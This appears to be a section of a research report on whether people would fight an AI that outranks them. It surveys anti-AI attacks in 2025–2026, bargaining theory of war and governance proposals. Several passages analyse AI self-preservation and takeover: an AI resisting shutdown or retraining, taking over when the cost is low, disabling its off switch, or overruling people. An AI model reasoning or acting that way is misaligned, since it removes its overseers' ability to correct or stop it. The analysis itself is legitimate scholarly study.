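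Recent sabotage has been rarer and less focused. In December 2026 a man in Oregon pleaded guilty over a January 2025 attack on a Tesla dealership. He threw petrol bombs that damaged seven vehicles and the showroom, and pointed what looked like a rifle at a customer, according to Townhall's *Oregon Man Pleads Guilty to Firebombing Tesla Dealership* (2026), which gives no motive. In The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, the researcher Mauro Lubrano attributes the wider wave of attacks on Tesla in 2025 to Elon Musk's work for President Trump. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that a German group that sabotaged a Tesla factory also objected to Musk, calling him a "techno-fascist".

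AI seems to have been the direct target in September 2026, when protesters wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on the masses to burn the data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). People have also vandalised robotaxis and delivery robots, which are easy to reach because they drive around in public.

### Attacks on people

Two attacks in April 2026 went further. In one, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had cleared the way for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Wu explains in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that residents of the neighbourhood had protested for months because they feared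 more pollution in an area that had already suffered from a lead works.

On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he tried to break in with a chair. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he was carrying a document that discussed the danger AI poses to humanity and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis and had committed "a property crime, at best".

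The cases were still open months later. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel. In July, a judge set the date of his next hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that by late October Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty and nobody had been arrested for the Indianapolis shooting.

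Exame was summarising *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The study classed both attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. Neither attack was organised enough to count as open conflict.

The groups that might have organised violent resistance refused to. Moreno-Gama had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which wants to pause the development of advanced AI, and had asked another group, Stop AI, whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after Stop AI told him it would. Both groups condemned violence after the attack. Doug McAdam, a sociologist who studies protest, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical fringe, and that it can make the moderates more credible. A government could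 also use the fringe to discredit the whole movement. Abrams notes that law enforcement has begun to monitor local opponents of data centres as a possible security threat.

Abrams argues that violence can seem the only answer to people whose government doesn't respond to them. The shooting in Indianapolis fits this, since it followed the defeat of a long peaceful protest. But many other residents who lost the same vote did not turn to violence. By December, Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) was describing how most opponents had turned to elections. A coalition of Black churches had warned Gibson and other councillors in April to expect a fight at election time, and data centres were now driving campaigns against sitting members. If councillors could not be voted out, some of these campaigners might turn to force, though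 the history of subordinate groups suggests that most would not.

### Whether rank was the motive

People in these cases acted for different reasons, and hardly any mentioned status. The Swing rioters wanted work and wages. Opponents of data centres worry about water, power bills and pollution. The saboteurs of the Tesla factory hated a rich man's political influence. The document found on Moreno-Gama concerns the danger that AI poses to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of such warnings, told The Straits Times that talk of extinction had radicalised Moreno-Gama. The closest these reports come to a complaint about status is an anonymous comment, quoted by Duffy, that AI is turning "what it means to be human" into a commodity.

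No AI outranks people yet, so even those who would find that unbearable have had no occasion to fight over it. The lack of such conflict is therefore not evidence that people don't care about ranking below an AI. For the same reason, the attacks of 2026 should not be treated as the start of a revolt against AI rule. The attackers chose targets they could find, but a superior AI running on thousands of machines in many countries would have no single location to attack. People who hated it might target its human supporters instead.

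People resisting foreign rulers have often attacked locals who worked with them. During Algeria's war of independence from France (1954–62), the main rebel movement killed several times as many Muslim civilians as European ones, according to official French figures, which come from only one side of the war. Many of the Muslims killed were village officials or people whom the rebels suspected of helping the French. If an AI ruled through local human officials, those officials would probably be in more danger than the AI.

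### Cosmists and Terrans

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted a war among humans over whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects trillions of times more capable than human ones. One side, the Cosmists, wants to build them and regards this as humanity's highest purpose, almost a religion. The other side, the Terrans, thinks no goal justifies the risk that the machines would wipe people out. A third group would join machine parts to their own brains, but de Garis thinks Terrans would come to see them as artilects too.

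De Garis's prediction of war depends on timing. Terrans could not defeat artilects once they exist, so they would have to stop the Cosmists from building them, by force if necessary. Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expects the war late this century and thinks it could kill billions, because the death tolls of the largest wars rose steeply from Napoleon's time to the Second World War. That extrapolation is weak, because no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, even though weapons have become far more destructive. The argument about timing is better, because even peaceful Terrans would have a reason to act early.

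The war would also need two camps able to fight it. De Garis says that his audiences split about equally when he asks them to vote. But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) found that 63 per cent of Americans in a representative 2023 survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Terrans would therefore outnumber their opponents, at least in the United States, though supporting a ban in a survey is far from being willing to kill for one.

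Cosmists currently have more money and official protection. The largest American technology companies plan to invest $725 billion this year, according to Fortune, mostly in data centres. Abrams reports that the Department of Justice has called Musk's AI company "vital" to national security work. Neither camp has an army, so a civil war would require the state to split, with some soldiers and police following each side.

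That would be hard to arrange, because Cosmists and Terrans live in the same towns and often in the same families. One person can also be divided. Altman, who builds advanced AI, has told the Senate that it could go "quite wrong", and de Garis called himself a Cosmist while dreading the war he predicted. There are many opposition groups, but they organise around local building projects, and a campaigner may stop once her power bill is capped.

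A war between states is easier to imagine, because states already have territory, armies and a chain of command. A country that had banned artilects might attack a rival that was about to finish one. But it would also fear the military power that the artilect would give its rival, so such a war could easily break out even if no one on either side cared about humanity's rank.

### A minority with an AI on its side

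De Garis sets his war before the machines exist. In the AI oligarchy scenario from the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, AI systems already govern part of the world, and it is the minority of people who accept their rule that wins the war. A simple model shows how much help such a minority would need. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when all the fighters on each side can shoot at all the others, a side's strength is

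*e* × *n*²,

where *n* is the number of fighters and *e* is how effective each one is. Suppose that 10 per cent of people accept the AI's rule, 90 per cent reject it, and everyone fights. The two sides are equally strong only if each fighter in the minority is 81 times as effective as an opponent. Real battles rarely follow the formula closely, but an AI that designed and built weapons might supply an advantage of that size.

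The minority could have more fighters than the majority, because hardly anyone fights in most wars. If the minority were 10% of the population and half of it took up arms, while only one in fifty of the majority did, the minority would have 5 fighters for every 100 people in the population and the majority fewer than 2. The size of each camp would then matter less than how committed its members were and how well they could organise. A majority that strongly disliked the AI but was comfortable under it might produce very few fighters.

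The scenario also requires an AI that is strong enough to change which side wins, but weak enough that its enemies can organise an army and its human allies can make a difference. A much stronger AI could find the rebels' leaders before they had any followers, and would have no use for human soldiers. A war between humans is therefore most likely in a middle period, when AI systems control much of industry and government but still depend on people to guard their buildings and obey their orders.

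The AI in the central case would also want to prevent such a war, because it cares about people on both sides. It might disarm both sides or keep them apart. The rebels would then be in conflict with the AI itself, and many would resent it for treating them like quarrelling children.

Estimates of how many people would accept a superior AI's rule are very uncertain, because survey answers depend heavily on which alternatives the pollsters offer. If the AI had cured the illnesses of many who first opposed it, most people might soon accept it. People who had lost high positions would then probably lead the rebels, as in Korea under Japan, and the former generals and ministers among them would at least know how to organise.

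### If some people think the AI is a person

People may also divide over whether an AI is a person, meaning a being with rights of its own. In the survey by Anthis and colleagues, one in five Americans thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. In 2024, Utah passed a law that bars the state from recognising an AI as a legal person.

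Whether people see an AI as a machine or a person changes what they count as violence. To someone who thinks it is a machine, switching it off is no worse than closing a factory, but someone who thinks it is a person may see the same act as murder and may feel entitled to use force to stop it. People have already broken the law on behalf of animals. Abrams mentions the Animal Liberation Front, whose members have raided laboratories and released the animals. Unlike an animal, an AI could ask people for help, and could do so very persuasively.

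The American conflict over abortion, which is partly about who counts as a person, gives a rough idea of how violent a dispute over whether AIs count as people could become. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, counts eleven murders connected with attacks on clinics and their staff since 1977, as well as many arsons and bombings. Nearly everyone on both sides has campaigned peacefully, and half a century of deep disagreement has not led to a war. A dispute over AI could differ because the AIs themselves might control weapons or run the power grid.

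People's views on whether an AI is a person need not match their views on whether it should govern. A woman might believe that an AI is a person and still refuse to let it govern her, just as she would refuse a brilliant, unelected foreigner. Her neighbour might think it a mindless tool and be glad to let it set the budget. As long as opinions mix in this way, opponents on one question may need each other's support on the other, which makes it harder for two hostile camps to form.

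The two disputes could merge over voting rights. If each conscious machine had one vote, as in Banks's Culture, an AI could gain votes by copying itself. If a town of 10,000 people recognised an AI as a person and 20,000 copies of it then moved in, the copies could win every local election without breaking any rule. Anyone who wanted humans to keep governing the town would then have a strong reason to deny that the AI was a person, even if they privately thought it was one.

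## When would a subordinate role lead to open conflict?

War destroys lives and property on both sides, so both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives three possible reasons why they fight anyway. The paper is about states, but its reasoning applies to any two sides that can either fight or make a deal, including people and an AI.

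### Three reasons to fight

Fearon imagines two people who have to divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. It exists because both sides lose something by fighting, so no grievance, however serious, can explain a war by itself. Something must also prevent the two sides from finding a settlement or keeping to it.

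One such obstacle is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and it may have a reason to lie about them. If both players in the example were sure they would win, each would demand at least $80, and no split would satisfy them both. Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian leaders' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and revealing its war plan might have ruined the plan.

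A superior AI could have the same trouble convincing people that they would lose. A weak AI might also claim to be invincible, and a strong one that showed people how it would defeat them would help them prepare. People might also exaggerate how much they hated being ruled to get better terms, so the AI could mistake a sincere complaint for a bluff and offer too little.

Fearon's second reason is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side will later be able to break it and can't bind itself not to. He compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

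The third reason for conflict is that the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. This seems the most relevant to a subordinate role, because two parties can't both have the highest rank.

### Can supreme rank be divided?

Fearon uses a throne as an example of a good that is hard to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns, but Fearon doubts that anyone thought of suggesting it, because it would have broken too many conventions. He finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three reasons for war, because most disputes have several parts that the sides can trade against each other, and one side can usually pay the other to give way.

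Control over a society is fairly easy to divide. For example, an AI could have the final say on medicine while a town made decisions about its own roads. Rank is harder to divide, because someone who can't bear to have anything above her gains little if the AI outranks her only some of the time. The AI also can't give up having better judgement than she does. It could offer her a larger house as compensation, but she might take the offer as a further insult.

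How people talk about rank could make it even harder to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites research suggesting that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and that leaders' arguments in a negotiation can make a territory seem indivisible too. A politician who had told voters that human self-rule was a sacred inheritance would struggle to trade part of it away later.

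But Powell argues that even a truly indivisible good doesn't explain why people fight over it. The two sides could draw lots instead, with the same odds that each would have in a war. If people had a 30 per cent chance of defeating the AI, they could hold a draw with three human tickets and seven AI tickets, and both sides would avoid the destruction of a war. The draw would be better than fighting however much people hated the idea of losing, because they would be just as likely to lose a war.

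A draw for supreme rank would fail because nobody could make the loser respect it. If the AI lost, it could probably seize society back the day after handing it over, and if people lost, they could rebel. Powell concludes that a dispute over an indivisible good is a commitment problem. On this view, supreme rank could be worth fighting over, but only because no one could enforce a peaceful way of deciding who gets it.

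### What resentment adds

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much difference a dislike of the role could make. Suppose people and an AI are in dispute over a good worth 100, such as control of an economy's output. If they fight, people win with probability *p* = 0.3, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. People can then expect 100 × 0.3 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so they will accept any settlement that gives them at least 20. The AI can expect 100 × 0.7 − 10 = 60, so it will concede at most 40. Any settlement that gives people a share between 20 and 40 would therefore keep the peace.

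Now let *d* be the status cost to people as a whole, in the same units. They bear it whenever the AI rules, whether they agreed to its rule or lost a war. If they settle for a share *x*, they get

*x* − *d*.

If they fight, they can expect

100*p* − (1 − *p*)*d* − 10.

The two are equal when *x* = 100*p* − 10 + *pd*, so this is the least that people will accept. The status cost *d* is multiplied by *p* because fighting removes it only if people win. When *d* is 25, their minimum rises from 20 to 27.5, and the AI can still satisfy them.

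| Chance that people win (*p*) | Status cost (*d*) | Least people accept | Most the AI gives | Is a settlement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 25 | 27.5 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 80 | 44 | 40 | No |
| 0.02 | 80 | Nothing | 12 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 1,100 | 14 | 12 | No |

No settlement is possible once *pd* is greater than 20, the total harm the war would do to the two sides. At *p* = 0.3, this happens when *d* passes about 67. At *p* = 0.02, *d* would have to be more than 1,000, ten times the value of everything in dispute. People with so small a chance of winning would rather accept nothing than fight, unless *d* were above 400.

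In this model, resentment leads to war only where people could win. They would stay at peace with an AI they hated but couldn't beat, and might fight one they only moderately disliked if they had a chance of winning. This agrees with the historical evidence that excluded groups seldom rebel and that larger ones rebel more often.

The example leaves out *L*, the welfare that people would lose by governing themselves. If they won the war, they would live with the results of their own worse decisions, so the term *pd* becomes *p*(*d* − *L*). When *d* and *L* are both 25, the least people will accept falls back to 20, the same as if they didn't mind the AI's rule. An AI that governed very well would therefore be safer from revolt even if it did nothing to make its subjects feel respected.

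The AI's own concern for people would also help keep the peace. Suppose it minds their losses in a war as much as its own, and so counts the loss from fighting as 20 instead of 10. It would then be willing to give people as much as 50, and at *p* = 0.3 peace would be impossible only if *d* exceeded 100. In the central case the AI does care about people, and it would presumably give them more than the minimum they would accept.

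### When power is shifting

War could also start between an AI and people who didn't mind being subordinate to it. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts of power can make a settlement impossible, because the side gaining power can't commit to being generous later.

For example, suppose that *d* is zero and the two sides have to divide a good worth 100 in each of ten periods. Each side still loses 10 by fighting a war, and the winner takes everything from then on. People have a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period. After that, the AI becomes much stronger, and people's chance falls permanently to 0.05.

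If people fight at once, they can expect 0.3 × 1,000 − 10 = 290. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole 100 in the first period. By the second period, a war would be worth only 0.05 × 900 − 10 = 35 to them, so a self-interested AI that set the terms would give them a total of 35 over the remaining nine periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 135 to them, and they do better by fighting at once.

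War is worth 290 to people and 690 to the AI, so a deal that gave people 300 and the AI 700 would leave each of them 10 better off. But at least 200 of the people's 300 would have to come after the first period, when the AI could break its promise. If people had to rely on later bargaining instead, peace would be worth only 155 to them, even if they got the most the AI would give up to avoid a fight.

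How fast people lose power matters as well as how much they lose. If their chance of winning a fight fell from 0.3 to 0.05 in four equal steps instead of one, the AI could avoid conflict by giving them about 86 in the first period, 74 in the second, 61 in the third and 49 in the fourth, and very little after that. At each point people would do as well by accepting as by fighting, though they would end up almost as powerless as after a single drop.

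A weakening side can have a reason to fight even if it doesn't expect an attack. According to Fearon, it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. He gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who ran a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have demanded more in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria. Fearon doubts that this fear could have caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to take the risk.

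People might reason the same way during a transition to AI rule, even if they didn't expect the AI to hurt anyone. They could fight while they still controlled armies and power stations, or later accept whatever place in society the AI gave them. Resentment would also matter most during the transition, because they would still have a real chance of winning. Afterward, their chance might be so small that even strong resentment would not start a war.

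People could trust an AI that sincerely cared about them to keep treating them well after it became stronger. In the central case people believe it would, so they would have no reason to fight over their future welfare. But gaining that confidence might take them decades, and power could shift sooner. They would need a separate assurance about their role, because an AI can keep people comfortable while breaking a promise to let them govern themselves.

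The danger would be greater if striking first gave a large advantage. Suppose that people's chance of winning were 0.4 if they attacked first and 0.15 if the AI did. If the good in dispute were worth 100 and fighting cost each side 10, people would attack unless they got at least 30, but the AI would attack rather than give up more than 25. No settlement would be stable, even with no resentment and no further shift in power. Fearon thinks that advantages this large are rare between states and usually only make other causes of war worse. They might be more common with AI, since people's best chance could be to switch it off before it noticed, and its best chance could be to disable the switch.

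Powell also describes how the cost of keeping the peace can become a motive for war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to pay indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union, the cost might drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then, he wrote, have to consider whether they had a duty to start a war at the best available moment. A society that had to pay indefinitely for inspectors, guards and backup systems against its own AI might be tempted to destroy it instead.

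### Models of people against AI

Three recent papers use game theory to explain how conflict between people and AI could start, but each depends on assumptions that a superior AI might not meet.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that can pursue long-term plans at least as well as people and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Under present law, the company that made such a system would own it. The company would want to switch it off or retrain it, because a system that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 per cent. The AI would try to prevent this, and its resistance could bring in the government. Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

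They think that trade between people and AIs could change this, because each side would gain more from continuing to trade than from destroying the other. But as Fearon's gunslinger example shows, repeated dealings don't make betrayal unwise if the first betrayal is fatal, since a dead partner can't retaliate. Trade would have to make each side prefer the other alive even when it could safely kill the other.

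Trade might keep the peace during the transition, while people still have something the AI wants, but do much less for them afterwards. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many think, because they may keep a comparative advantage at some tasks even after AIs surpass them at everything. But a bystander such as the chemist has little to sell to the AI, so he would have to rely on its goodwill or on his political rights.

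Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory more directly in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought such a war. He expects commitment problems because AI may improve in sudden jumps, as in the example with ten periods. He also thinks a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or to treat prisoners decently, but an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so the two sides might not find any rule that protects both.

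Goldstein assumes that the AIs have roughly human-level power. He says that models of strategy stop being interesting when one side is vastly stronger, and compares this to humans stepping on anthills. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* similarly objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane. If the AI is vastly stronger, *p* in the worked example is close to zero, and people get whatever the AI chooses to give them.

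This limits what the theory can explain about the central case, but the theory is still relevant. Making better decisions doesn't immediately give an AI more power. For example, an AI could be wiser than any government but still run on electricity that people could cut off. Goldstein's model would apply for as long as people could do the AI serious harm.

In both papers, AIs are often in a low position. Goldstein thinks the most likely cause of a civil war may be that governments treat AIs as slaves, and Salib and Goldstein begin with AIs that companies own. In this report's central case, people are the subordinates. An AI that rebelled against being switched off, and won, could put people in that position, so a conflict over the AI's status could come before any conflict over people's status.

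Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes a game of trust and pre-emption. An AI earns a reward of 1 in each period for as long as it runs, and values each later period at a fraction γ of the one before. There is a probability *q* in each period that people will switch it off. It can stay under their control and accept this risk, or pay a cost *C* to take over and remove the risk for good. Staying is worth

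1 / (1 − γ(1 − *q*)),

and taking over is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk in each period, staying is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI gains from a takeover if *C* is less than about 49.

Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation can last. He argues that if the AI would gain or break even, people who know this will try to shut it down, the AI will expect them to, and there will be no stable peace.

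He assumes that there is only one AI and one human authority, that each knows the other's incentives, and that an attempted takeover always succeeds. These assumptions all favour this conclusion. His argument about the equilibrium is also informal, because he doesn't derive the risk of shutdown from what people would choose to do.

Most importantly, neither side can make an offer in this model. If people could convincingly promise to reduce the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, staying would be worth about 91 to the AI, and it would take over only if its losses from doing so were less than about 8. With no risk of shutdown, staying would be worth 100 and a takeover could never be better. So in this model, the AI's only reason to attack is the human threat to switch it off. People who make that threat to protect themselves may be causing the attack they fear, but giving up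 the switch would be very risky if they had misjudged the AI's motives.

Saklakov considers a misaligned AI that doesn't care what happens to people and an aligned one that would rather be switched off than disobey them. The AI in the central case fits neither type. An AI that cares a great deal about people's welfare could still overrule them, and might take control as gently as it could because it thought they would be better off. None of the three papers assumes that people mind having lower status, so they can't show how people would react to a takeover that harmed nobody.

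### Who would do the fighting?

The worked example treats humanity as one player, with one probability of winning and one level of dislike for being ruled. In reality, some people would lose much more than others, and those who lost most might be the ones who decided whether to fight.

Powell shows how a government can start a war that is bad for its own country. Suppose the AI offers people a settlement worth 30, when fighting would be worth only 20 after losses of 10. Whoever leads the human side keeps 80 per cent of what it gets, and leaders who lose office keep 20 per cent. The present leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of staying in office if they settle and a 90 per cent chance if they win a war. They can expect about 8 from the settlement and 22 from the war, before losses. Even if they bore all the human side's losses themselves, they would prefer to fight.

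The figures are invented, and real leaders also care about their country. But a superior AI would threaten the position of nearly every minister and general, so their interests could easily differ from those of their citizens. Divisions among humans could also prevent a war, because the AI could offer generous terms to people who didn't mind its rule and leave the rest with too few allies to win.

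Individuals also have a reason to free-ride, meaning to leave the fighting to others. Suppose that a million volunteers would give people a 0.3 chance of victory, and that each adds an equal part of it. If living under human rule is worth $1 million to one woman, joining is worth only 30 cents to her, because she would enjoy the victory whether or not she had fought, and joining could get her killed. So even a population with a large *d* and a fair chance of winning might not produce an army.

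States overcome free-riding by taxing and conscripting people, and rebels have to find some other way. During the transition, governments could still order soldiers to fight an AI or a country building one. Once the AI was in charge, its opponents would have to rely on volunteers. This is another reason to think the transition would be more dangerous than the settled rule that followed.

Yet some people do volunteer for very dangerous causes. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood interviewed peasants in El Salvador, where left-wing guerrillas fought the government from 1980 to 1992. Many peasants helped the guerrillas while the army and its allies were killing suspected supporters. In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador* (2003), Wood found that many of them acted from moral conviction, or to defy the forces that had killed their relatives and neighbours. She also describes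 a "pleasure in agency", the pride that people who had always taken orders felt in changing their own history. The hope of getting land doesn't explain their support well, because peasants who stayed out of the struggle could often farm abandoned land too.

These motives don't fit the usual theory of war. Fearon says war is wasteful for both sides unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake. The people Wood describes did get something from taking part, though it was closer to self-respect than enjoyment. In the worked example, let *v* be the value of fighting itself, win or lose. The least that people will accept becomes 100*p* − 10 + *pd* + *v*, and no settlement is possible when *pd* + *v* exceeds 20. If *v* were above 20, people would fight even an AI they had no chance of defeating. The same term could represent the shame of agreeing to be ruled, for those who would rather lose than consent.

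Fearon suggests that a small nation may also have a practical reason to fight a losing war, which is to show that it is hard to subdue, citing the Finns and the Chechens. This makes sense against an enemy that has to guess how much resistance to expect, but it would make less sense against an AI that already knew how determined people were, or that could defeat them with hardly any effort or losses.

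Wood's evidence comes from El Salvador, where peasants were poor and the army murdered civilians, so much of their defiance was a response to violence that the AI in the central case would not commit. Pleasure in agency also depends partly on feeling that the struggle is achieving something, which would be hard against an opponent that anticipated every move. So *v* would probably be much smaller for most people under a kind and very capable AI than it was in El Salvador. It could still be large for a few people who thought it shameful to obey a machine, and no settlement that left the AI in charge would satisfy them.

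Even if we knew all these quantities, we could not say exactly when a war would begin. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in fighting. Two societies with equally resentful people and equally capable AIs could go through the same transition, and only one might end up at war.

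## Which arrangements could keep the peace?

An arrangement can prevent a war by reducing how much status people lose, by making the AI's promises easier to trust, or by leaving people no chance of winning. A superior AI would probably bring about the third without anyone planning it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have mostly proposed ways to do the first two.

### People decide and the AI advises

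The simplest arrangement leaves final decisions with people. In the town that wanted its road closed, the AI would tell the residents how many accidents and how much delay to expect from each option, and they would vote. Nearly half the participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey preferred something like this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) recommends laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. If the arrangement worked, it would prevent most of the loss of status, because people would no longer be subordinate. They would also have less need to trust the AI's promises, since they could stop taking its advice.

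The main objection is that voting would no longer give people real power. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is, until people are sovereign only in name. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could reinforce itself. Institutions treat human judgement as a slow, expensive step and skip it when they can. People then get less practice and judge worse, which gives institutions more reason to skip it.

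Even a diligent council would learn to give way to the AI if its members cared about the residents. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions with a right answer, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the council 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 89 per cent of the time. As the AI improved, overruling it would look more irresponsible.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a similar loss for one person. It compares what she could have achieved without an adviser with what she achieves by responding to one, judging both by her original goals. As the adviser's influence grows, she could achieve less by ignoring it, even if her goals stay the same. A benevolent adviser may make up for this, but she would be in a worse position than before if she stopped trusting it.

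One reply is that taking good advice is a way of exercising control. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI with the right motives could increase people's effective control, and that refusing to hand decisions to it might be a grave mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A patient who always follows her surgeon's advice still has control if she can refuse it or find another surgeon.

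By this standard, the council would have to be able to run the town with a different adviser, or with none. It could stay in practice by making some decisions before seeing the AI's advice, though the town would have to accept the extra mistakes. The council's vote would also still matter on questions that have no right answer, such as how much delay to accept for a quiet street. The AI might influence that choice by how it presented the figures, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to argue for people's own interests.

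### Places where people rule themselves

Another arrangement gives people part of the world to run without the AI. That part could be a territory or an area of life. Yudkowsky, for example, proposed keeping superintelligences out of the area where people make their own future. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar system for human societies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which many communities each set their own rules and anyone may leave their community.

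A territory would lower the status cost most for the people who bear most of it, because they could move there. If a small minority bore half of the total, giving that minority a country might make a settlement possible in the bargaining example where a status cost of 80 had ruled one out. A person who left would also show, as no survey can, that her status cost *c* was greater than *L*, the welfare she lost through worse government. If very few left, and the territory was a decent place to live, the calm among those who stayed would be better evidence that they were content than it would be if they had no way to leave.

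Autonomy of this kind has sometimes kept the peace. In 1921 the League of Nations decided that the Åland Islands, whose people spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden, should belong to Finland but keep their language and self-government. The settlement has lasted for more than a century. But the islanders had Sweden next door and could complain to the League, whereas people under a superior AI would have no outside power to appeal to.

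A weaker people without a protector has often done worse. In 1867 the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that it would take no more of their reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress later opened the land to settlers without that consent, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to break the treaty. So giving people territory doesn't solve the commitment problem by itself. It might make matters worse for the AI, because a territory with its own factories could build weapons, and the AI might want to carry out inspections to prevent that.

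Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists in these cultures have better materials and wider audiences than ever, and their nations have closer ties with one another, but they have little influence within the states around them. People who mainly want to run their own lives might accept a similar position under an AI, but it would not satisfy anyone who can't bear to have a superior, because humans would hold their territory only with the AI's permission.

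The hardest objection is that an AI that cared about people would often be tempted to break its promise not to interfere, for reasons most of us would respect. Suppose a child in the human territory has a fatal disease that the AI could cure in an afternoon and the local doctors can't. The AI could save her only by intervening, and then the people there wouldn't fully govern themselves.

Governments already compromise in similar cases. The United States lets Amish parents take their children out of school early, but its courts will order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds. An AI could likewise let adults take risks while saving children's lives and letting those children leave when they grow up. However, a more capable AI could save children from more dangers, so its interventions might gradually leave parents little freedom in how they raise their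 children.

### Law that binds both sides

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs share human values and more about whether AIs obey the law. In a post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he writes that living among far more capable robots should be "much like the case of choosing a nation in which to retire." A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares most that the local people respect her property. Hanson expects that if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, people's savings would buy them a comfortable but not central place in society.

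In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares this with the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal, in which people could prove that AI systems, and every system those systems built, would always have benign values. Hanson thinks that even attempting to reach this ideal would require very strict controls. He would rather have older generations pay younger ones, under enforced contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

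Law is meant to give people a reason to trust AIs. A lone AI that promised to respect people's property could change its mind, but *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that many AIs trading with one another would need courts and contracts, as people do. An AI that robbed people would then threaten property rules that the other AIs relied on. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can.

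*might law save us from uncaring ai*, a LessWrong post, explains why a legal system can protect the weak. Anyone strong enough to dominate a weaker party still faces a much stronger group committed to upholding the law. Most people already depend on this protection. Any one of us would be helpless if everybody else decided to take our house, but we don't worry much about it.

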